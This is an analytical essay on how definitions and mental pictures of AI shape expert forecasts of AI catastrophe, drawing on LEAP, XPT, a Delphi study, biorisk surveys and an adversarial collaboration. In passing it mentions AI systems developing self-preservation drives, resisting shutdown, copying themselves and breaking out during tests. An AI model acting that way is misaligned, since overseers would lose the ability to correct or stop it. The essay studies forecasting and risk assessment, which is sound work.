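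Showing that AI played some part is easier, but this becomes less informative as AI spreads. People don't classify modern wars as electrical disasters, even though all of them involve electricity.

Researchers have no standard way of sorting these cases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews many schemes and describes the choice of categories as "fairly subjective". Its own scheme lists weapons of mass destruction built with AI's help as a risk from intentional human action, but it lists the hazard, or potential source of harm, as an AI model with the relevant capabilities. An attack with such a weapon would therefore be attributed to people if events are sorted by who acted, but to AI if they are sorted by hazard.

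Published forecasts also define AI catastrophe differently. Hadshar lists several forecasts with their definitions in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus covered a catastrophe "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" that kills more than 10% of people, which seems to exclude an attack by terrorists whose chatbot worked as they wanted. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked whether "superintelligent AI" would kill a billion people, which excludes anything done with less advanced systems. The answers, 3.99% and 5% by 2100, are close but cover different sets of events.

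### The death of a tenth of humanity

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period (more than 800 million people today) within that period. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this a "global AI-related catastrophe" when presenting the forecasts, but its introduction describes a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". The terrorists' germ would clearly be related to AI, but it is debatable whether AI would have directly caused the deaths.

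Experts answered separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. The medians were:

| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

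The institute also asked about a catastrophe of this size from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% with rapid progress. Dividing each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes gave a median share of 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

In their written explanations, experts who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming involved in every path to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a smaller share disagreed and considered the other main dangers substantial even without AI.

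This disagreement is partly about what will happen, since experts may differ on whether AI will help to start the next great war, and partly about what counts as AI-related. For example, two experts could both expect commanders to consult an AI system before a nuclear war, but only one of them might call the war AI-related. The published medians don't show how much of the disagreement is of each kind.

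Under rapid progress, subtracting the 10% for AI from the 15% for all causes leaves 5 points for catastrophes unrelated to AI. The institute's summary gives no total for slow progress, but an AI estimate of 2% and an AI share of 30% imply a total of about 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. This calculation is rough, because medians don't have to combine this neatly. If experts thought rapid progress would make pandemics and wars more likely but filed those events under other headings, the remainder should be larger under rapid progress. Since it hardly changes, they seem to have filed nearly all the extra danger under AI. They may have counted AI-assisted wars and pandemics as AI-related, or they may have counted narrowly but expected almost all the extra danger to come from AI systems acting on their own.

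### The same danger under the heading of pandemics

Surveys can also ask how likely a pandemic is, with an AI capability as a condition. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

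Such an epidemic counted whether or not AI was involved, so nobody had to decide whether it would be an AI catastrophe. The estimated risk is still 1.2 percentage points higher in the world with the more capable AI, which suggests that AI would contribute about 80% of the risk there. An expert who counts only epidemics that needed AI would therefore report an AI risk of about 1.2% a year, and one who counts any epidemic in which AI was used could report up to 1.5%. An expert who counts only epidemics caused by AI systems acting on their own might report a risk near zero.

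This calculation assumes that the two worlds differ only in AI's ability in virology. But experts may have also taken a high test score as a sign of faster AI progress in general, which would bring other dangers and perhaps better defences.

The heading also matters for policy, because an official who files the danger under AI or under biology may think only of measures from that field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate was 1.25% for a scenario where AI let half of non-experts do dangerous work that now takes specialist skill. It fell to 0.4% with one measure from each field: AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

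Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If experts had kept to their conditional forecast, later estimates should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' median probability for 2028 was also 0.3%, although the event now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. A quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

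The two groups were made up differently, so the comparison is loose. Some people may not have known about o3's result, or may have decided that such tests matter less than they once seemed to. Describing a specific AI capability may also have raised the earlier estimate by drawing attention to that capability, much as the phrase "human inability to control" may have raised researchers' estimates in ESPAI.

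The later group then learned that, in a trial, access to language models had not measurably helped novices with laboratory work. Most forecasters had expected it to help. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they were told to imagine a later trial in which the models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median therefore moved in line with the evidence, even though the forecasters disagreed enormously about the size of the risk.

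### Fraud with and without AI

Cybercrime raises the same problem, since criminals commit fraud without AI but may soon use it in almost every attempt. In the ninth wave of LEAP, experts forecast the yearly losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI. Their median forecasts were $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid.

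Filling in the missing years with straight lines gives total losses from 2026 to 2030 of about $171 billion with slow progress and $242 billion with rapid progress. The Delphi study described earlier set its threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $100 billion over roughly the same five years. If AI plays some part in most of this crime, American losses alone would pass the threshold even with slow progress. If only the extra losses from rapid progress count, the total is about $70 billion, which is below the threshold. That understates AI's contribution, because criminals also use AI in the slow scenario. Still, two Delphi experts who accepted these forecasts could have disagreed about whether the losses would be a catastrophe.

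### What counts in three surveys

XPT, LEAP and the Delphi study all produced probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but they defined one differently.

| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 | Delphi study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | more than 10% of humans die within five years | more than 10% of humans die within five years | more than a million deaths, $100 billion of losses, or comparable harm of another kind |
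| Link to AI | AI "will cause" it, in the wording of the extinction question | "AI-related", or "directly caused by AI" | harm from any of 24 risks, including people using AI as a weapon |
| Assumption | none | slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | no new safeguards aimed at AI |
| Experts' estimate by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% or 1% | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone |
| Experts' estimate by 2100 | 12% | 2% or 10% | not asked |

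The Delphi study counts harms with the loosest link to AI. Saeri and colleagues put harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could equally come from misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. AI can also be several steps away from the harm. Under "false information", for example, an AI system inadvertently spreads a falsehood, and people who believe it make decisions that injure them.

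The gap between the Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 1% could come entirely from the definition of harm. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. If each tenfold increase in deaths made a catastrophe about a third as likely, an estimate of 21.5% for the lower threshold would correspond to about 1% for the higher one. Nobody knows how quickly the probability falls, but a drop of this size wouldn't be surprising. The Delphi study also counts events that meet a financial threshold, which widens the gap further. Saeri and colleagues also point to the difference in death tolls when comparing their results with earlier tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

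Definitions do much less to explain why XPT's experts gave higher estimates than LEAP's. The harm is the same in both, and LEAP's phrase "AI-related" covers at least as much as XPT's "will cause". If the wording mattered, LEAP's estimates should be higher. Yet LEAP's experts gave 10% by 2100 even when they assumed rapid progress, while XPT's gave 12% without that assumption. The difference more likely comes from who answered, what experts had learned in the four years between the surveys, or the months of discussion in XPT.

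XPT's best-known disagreement also remains whichever catastrophes are counted as AI-related. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, far below the experts' 12%. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe of this size from any cause was 9.05%, so their estimate would have been lower than the experts' even if they had called every one of those catastrophes AI-related. Superforecasters may have filed a nuclear war that AI helped to start under "nuclear" while experts filed it under "AI", but such differences can't explain the whole gap, so the two groups must have disagreed about what will happen.

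Forecasters in the tournament could easily have counted an event twice. Their written arguments about AI mention germs that an AI system might develop or release, and AI leading to nuclear war. Superforecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear catastrophe separately, at 4%, and most of them later estimated the risks from engineered and natural pathogens, at 0.8% and 1%. If many of them had counted the same events under two headings, the estimates for separate causes should add up to more than their estimate of the total risk, which was 9.05%. Those estimates, including the ones for AI and for other natural disasters (0.05%), add up to about 8%. Adding medians is only approximate, but large-scale double counting looks unlikely.

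### A different event behind a similar headline

Each counting rule defines a different event, so these differences are not framing effects. The expert in the first table could consistently answer 1%, 3% and 6% to three clearly worded questions.

The distinction is harder to draw when a question says only "AI-related". Each respondent then has to decide what counts, and the rest of the survey may influence that decision. An expert might count the terrorists' germ as an AI catastrophe in a survey about AI but leave it out when answering the same question in a survey about disease. An experimenter who compared the two surveys could easily mistake the resulting change in answers for a change in how dangerous the expert thought the world was.

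Readers of headlines get even less information about what an estimate covers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi result as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The experts' estimate also covered a $100 billion loss in which nobody died. A reader who compared this 20% with LEAP's 1% might conclude that one group of experts considered mass death 20 times as likely as the other did, even though both groups could hold the same beliefs.

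Rankings of dangers can mislead in the same way. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance and an AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance. Suppose one of those 4 percentage points stood for wars that AI would start, and the forecasters had counted them only under "nuclear". Moving that point to AI would give 3% for nuclear weapons and 3.13% for AI, which would reverse the order even though nobody had changed their mind about how likely a nuclear war was.

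## How firmly experts hold their picture of AI

A survey question may describe AI as something people could lose control of, but an expert may already think of AI as ordinary software or as something closer to a new species. If that picture is firm, the expert's estimate should depend little on the question's category and could depend heavily on the expert's own. Studies have found that experts hold such pictures and that those with different pictures give very different estimates, but there is much less evidence that the pictures cause the estimates.

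### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's survey, which included the reading experiment described in the first section, began by asking 111 AI experts to rate how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded.

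Experts who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Experts who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", and says that people with the agent view see future AIs as more like species than tools. That comparison is Field's interpretation, since none of the nine statements mentions a species.

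The worldviews are also less separate than their names suggest. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who thinks people have exaggerated a real danger can consistently hold both views, but that position fits neither worldview. In written comments, some experts described other pictures of the risk, such as corporations using AI unethically or slow damage to society from inequality and fake news.

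Experts who knew more about AI safety tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Experts who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people. Among experts who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

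Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But a handful of people could have produced most of the −0.23. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. They know these terms from their work. On the five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.13 for the whole sample, a gap of 1.3 times the typical spread of answers. Suppose their familiarity with instrumental convergence was above average by 1.5 times the typical spread. The gap between them and everyone else would then contribute

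−(0.09/0.91) × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ −0.19

to the correlation. Knowing the term might therefore make almost no difference among the other 91%.

### A short text against a settled view

In the reading experiment, none of the four texts changed opinions significantly. Field takes this as support for the view that experts have robust worldviews, but with only about 22 readers per text, the experiment was too small to show that. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts at the usual 5% threshold, the standardised difference would have to be about

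2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.84

On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, this is a full point on the five-point scale, enough to move the average reader from "neutral" to "disagree". Few texts that take under five minutes to read could do that. The phrase about human inability to control AI had an effect of 0.13 in ESPAI, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 900 readers per text.

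Field asked the same people before and after the reading, so comparing their changes of opinion could reveal smaller effects. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 0.84 to about 0.53, which is still large. A much bigger experiment of this kind would still measure agreement rather than probability estimates.

### Months of argument

XPT gave its participants far more time to change their minds. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for months, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. The median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected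 it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both groups underestimated progress.

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The organisers tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate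 how much experts in general disagree.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median still fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore can't explain these sceptics' low estimates.

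Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Another credited the project's discussions, going from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The definition of existential catastrophe excluded those futures, so that person had moved some probability to another category and may have been no less worried.

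The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

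The forecasts of two participants, called Riley and Flint in the report, show why the answer would settle so little. Riley, who was concerned, started at 30% and would go up to 35% if METR found these abilities, or down to 24% if it didn't. Flint, a sceptic, started at 1.1% and would go up to 1.3% if METR found them, or stay at 1.1% if it didn't. Discovering that AI had dangerous abilities would push their estimates slightly further apart. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The break-ins during tests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are close to what the sceptics had in mind, so new estimates from the same people would show whether they had predicted their own reactions correctly.

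There is some reason to doubt that the experts had a firm picture of AI. One question asked how their estimates would change if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned group had about ten minutes to answer, this was one of the events that would have worried them most. When they had about an hour, the median participant said it would lower their estimate to 17%, perhaps because such disasters could provoke a strong response while there was still time. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The experts' main estimates were much steadier than their accounts of what would change them. The project used percentages throughout, so it didn't test whether answering in odds, which had drastically lowered the public's estimates, would change the experts' estimates too.

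### Ants, aliens and the millennium bug

The concerned group often reasoned from the history of species. When humans arrived, large mammals died out on most continents, and the group expected something similar if AI became much more capable than people. One participant imagined far more intelligent aliens who needed a different atmosphere and would change ours without caring what happened to us.

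The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. One cited the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 as a predicted disaster that had little bearing on reality, and pointed out that old technologies stay in use long after people predict they will disappear. Sceptics also argued that hackers and testers would probe any critical AI system as they do other software, and that society would act like an immune system, with people responding to early harm from AI before it became fatal. They gave more weight to the possibility that AI would remain a tool and affect the world much as the internet has.

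These pictures resemble Field's tool and agent, but choosing the same comparison didn't lead people to the same conclusion. The concerned participants had in mind animals that died out because people wanted land and food. Sceptics also used other species, but they were thinking of animals that would be too much trouble to exterminate. One said that people mostly leave ants alone, and another that nobody would hunt down every last cockroach.

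Their discussion of ants led to the more useful question of how much effort extinction would take. A concerned participant asked whether the sceptics would be more worried if an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. One said yes, and another thought that people might eliminate ants if it were that easy. The sceptics could accept the comparison with ants and still change their estimates, because the estimates depended on how much effort extinction would take.

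A participant in the concerned group identified another source of the gap. Sceptics tend to assume that humanity will survive unless several things go wrong, while the concerned group assumes that it will perish unless several things go right. Suppose a sceptic thinks disaster requires five steps and gives each a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of disaster is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A concerned person might think survival requires five safeguards and give each a 95% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These invented inputs nearly reproduce the groups' starting medians of 0.10% and 25%, although none of them sounds extreme. People who think of AI as another technology will naturally ask how it could destroy humanity, while those who think of it as a superior species will ask how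 humanity could survive.

The gap was much smaller when the groups considered a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome from AI before 2100 at 35%, and the sceptics put it at 7.6%. The difference was less than fivefold, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe. Over the next thousand years, the estimates were 40% and 30%. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

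### What podcast guests disagree about

Public arguments about AI give similar evidence from a larger group. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. They sorted each argument's premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for where the two conflicted.

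Of the basic disagreements Koçak and colleagues found, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts, 11% about values and roughly 4% about definitions. The figure for definitions may understate how much the category matters, because the researchers counted some disputes about what kind of thing AI is under other headings. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, argued that an existential disaster gives nobody a second chance. Whether the history of countermeasures applies to AI is a question about the right reference class, but the researchers counted it as a disagreement about facts.

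They summarise the debate over existential risk as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process that will develop in ways its makers can't foresee. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents. The two studies used different people and methods, so their similar findings make it more likely that the division is real. But people don't always give their true reasons in public, and a podcast host's guests aren't a random sample of experts.

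LeCun and Yampolskiy also compared AI to software. LeCun said that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AIs like a spam filter. Yampolskiy said that keeping an advanced AI safe forever would be like writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. So knowing that an expert thinks of AI as software isn't enough to predict their estimate. The estimate may also depend on whether the expert has in mind that programmers fix bugs or that they never find them all.

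### Who changed their minds at a public talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

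| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their estimates most, as in some of the experiments on the public. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, compared with 33% of the whole audience. If each expert had had a 33% chance of doing so, the probability that none would was about 2%. At 22%, the rate among people who had heard "a great deal", it was about 8%. The experts were therefore probably less likely than newcomers to raise their estimates, but they may have been no different from other well-informed people.

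The experts' estimates may have stayed steady because they had already taken the arguments into account, rather than because they were stubborn. A new argument might have changed their estimates. The experts described their own knowledge of the arguments about AI risk as "expert level", and they may not have been AI researchers.

The cause of the rise among newcomers is harder to determine. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The talk also combined arguments with a picture of what AI is, so even with good controls, researchers couldn't attribute the change to the picture alone.

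### Does the category come before the estimate?

People who see AI as a tool tend to worry less about it, but this correlation would be the same whether the picture caused the low estimate, the estimate caused the picture, or something else caused both.

If the picture causes the estimate, experts who revise a comparison should also revise their number. Two participants in the adversarial collaboration described doing this. A member of the concerned group had looked at how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived, and lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% on learning that this record was less bleak than it had seemed. A sceptic raised theirs from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens an established one, during a period when AIs were gaining power but not yet clearly superior. These are the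 participants' own explanations, and both changes were small compared with the disagreement between the groups. The first reduced an estimate by about a quarter, whereas getting from 22.9% to the sceptics' final median of 0.12% would mean dividing it by about 190.

The estimate may instead come first. People who already feel that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't, may look for comparisons that justify the feeling. If so, people with different estimates should draw opposite lessons from the same comparison, as they did with ants and software. How they argue may also depend on their position. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that sceptics can cite the historical record, while anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory. Another asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they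 trust them only on AI, they may be defending a conclusion they already hold.

This explanation doesn't fit the participant who had studied other human species. When the record proved less alarming, that participant lowered the estimate instead of finding a grimmer comparison. Some estimates also change without any comparison. One sceptic went from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, a hundredfold increase, and said the final revision had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

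People's training or social circle could also shape both their picture of AI and their estimate. If so, the correlation between the two should shrink among people with the same background. Field's correlations don't test this because they combine academics, engineers and safety researchers, but the calculation above shows how much of such a correlation a small group could produce. In XPT, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The two groups may have differed in their concern about AI long before anyone presented an argument.

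How researchers recruit experts can have a similar effect on a survey's results. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median AI researcher in ESPAI had said 5% for much the same outcome within 100 years. The summit brought together people who work on existential risk, most of whom presumably chose that work because they already thought the danger was serious. For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues chose risk specialists because generalist forecasters can't easily tell 24 risks apart. They accepted that the specialists' probabilities might be less accurate.

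People who share a background still give different estimates. Estimates at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of this spread came from people defining disempowerment differently. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

The adversarial collaboration also suggests that experts' views depend on whom they trust. The most informative of the proposed questions for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more concerned about AI. One of the most informative for the concerned group was whether AI safety researchers would change their minds, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from that. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. This is reasonable,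 but it means the same news can persuade one group and not the other.

Background and recruitment seem to best explain the large gaps between groups, because those gaps existed before the debates and hardly changed during them. The category may still matter within a group, where one comparison moved an estimate by about 5 percentage points. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether the category or the estimate comes first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that repeated surveys such as LEAP may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Most of LEAP's forecasters gave similar answers about AI's impact nine months apart. To separate cause from effect, the survey would also have to record the comparison each person had in mind.

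## How to ask so that category effects show

Most surveys give each expert one description of a risk and record one number. That number alone doesn't show how much, if at all, the description affected it. Researchers have proposed several ways of asking that would show this, though most of the evidence for them comes from fields other than AI.

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of category effects. In ESPAI, it showed that a phrase about human inability to control AI raised researchers' estimates by a standardised difference of 0.13. But detecting an effect that small takes many participants, and the result is a group average. Other methods can reveal something about a single expert's answers.

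### Checking the whole against the parts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend checking forecasts for logical consistency, especially when nobody can check them against events. For example, a forecaster shouldn't give war in one region a higher probability than war anywhere in the world.

To apply this to AI, a researcher could ask for the probability of a catastrophe and then for the probability of each kind, including "any other kind". If the kinds overlap, their probabilities may add up to more than the probability of a catastrophe, but never to less. An expert who gives 5% for a catastrophe and 1% for each of all three kinds has made a mistake.

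Experts who see the whole and the parts together can adjust their estimates to agree, so the researcher should record the first answers before pointing out any conflict. Asking a random half of the experts about the parts first would also show whether listing the parts changes their estimate of the whole. Comparing the whole with its parts can't detect a description that raises every estimate in proportion.

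Karger and colleagues also suggest dropping the answer options. Instead of dividing 100% among ranges of deaths, forecasters would name the number of deaths that they think has a 10% chance of being exceeded, then the numbers for 1% and 0.1%. Partition dependence cannot arise without a list of ranges. But the format may have its own effect, as asking for years instead of probabilities did in ESPAI, so it would be safer to give each format to half of the experts.

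### Asking for several comparisons

Green and Armstrong (2004) argue in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* that people tend to stop looking for analogies once they find one that supports their forecast. They give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose officials relied only on a comparison with Milford Haven in Britain when the agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

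In Green and Armstrong's alternative, experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each is to the new case, and note how each turned out. An administrator then takes the outcome of the most similar analogy as the forecast. Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts without the procedure chose the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Forecasts from the procedure were right 46% of the time overall, 56% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and 38% when the expert had thought of only one.

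In 22 cases, experts listed analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right in 25% of cases, but forecasts that followed the experts' own analogies would have been right in 45%. So asking AI experts for comparisons may not be enough, because they may ignore the comparisons when they choose a number.

The evidence is modest. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the two methods at random, and people who can think of several analogies may simply know more. Combining all the analogies also gave less accurate forecasts (39% to 40%) than using the most similar one. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, however, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that for private-equity investments, a whole reference class worked better than a few familiar analogies. Perhaps the conflict experts' analogies were too mixed to work as a reference class.

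### Averaging very different base rates

An expert who has several reference classes still needs to combine them. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects classes that might inform the risk of extinction from superhuman AI over 50 years, with reasons for and against each one. The table uses three of the resulting rates and an imaginary expert's weights.

| Reference class | Base rate | Weight | Rate × weight |
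|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a much more intelligent species arose | 6.69% | 20% | 1.338% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.29% | 30% | 0.687% |
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 50% | 0.003% |

The weighted arithmetic mean is the sum of the last column, or 2.03%. The weighted geometric mean multiplies the rates together after raising each to the power of its weight:

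6.69^0.2 × 2.29^0.3 × 0.00539^0.5 ≈ 0.14%

The expert's answer therefore differs by a factor of 15 depending on the type of average. The choice would hardly have mattered if the three rates had been 4%, 3% and 2%, because the averages would then have been 2.7% and 2.6%.

Each base rate in the table is itself an arithmetic mean of several estimates, so using geometric means there too widens the gap further. Freitas-Groff gives geometric means for the three classes: 0.524%, 0.0645% and 0.000365%. With the same records and the same expert's weights, combining these geometrically gives 0.0074%, or about 1 in 14,000, compared with about 1 in 49 for arithmetic means throughout.

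A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving AI Risk* gives an example where the geometric mean of probabilities fails. Suppose you flip a fair coin to choose between two other coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two don't add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this, but it barely changes the AI example, where the result is still 0.14%.

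The right average depends on what the weights mean. If the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI resembles a new species and a 50% chance that it resembles an asteroid, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. If each class gives a rough estimate of the same risk that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the geometric mean makes more sense. Experts should choose which mean to use before they see the results.

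The two averages are also sensitive to different errors. In the table, the species class accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic mean, although it has the smallest weight. If the asteroid class's rate were a tenth as high, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall by two-thirds. A single class with a rate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest value.

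Averaging rates that measure different things doesn't make them comparable. A serious product defect is much milder than extinction, so the 2.29% is a poor match for the other two classes. Rates vary greatly with severity. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* reports that events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade have happened at a rate of about 2% a year since 1500, but for events that killed 10%, the rate is 0.2%.

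### Breaking the forecast into a tree

A conditional tree divides a distant question into nearer ones. If U is an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C is an earlier warning event, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose an expert gives the warning event a 20% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 12% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The tree then gives an overall risk of 2.4% + 1.6% = 4%. If experts who read about an "arms race" enter the same numbers in the tree but answer 8% when asked directly, the label has changed their overall impression without changing the forecasts behind it. If they instead raise the chance of the warning event to 40%, the tree gives 6%, and the label has changed their forecast of the warning event, which will be settled much sooner.

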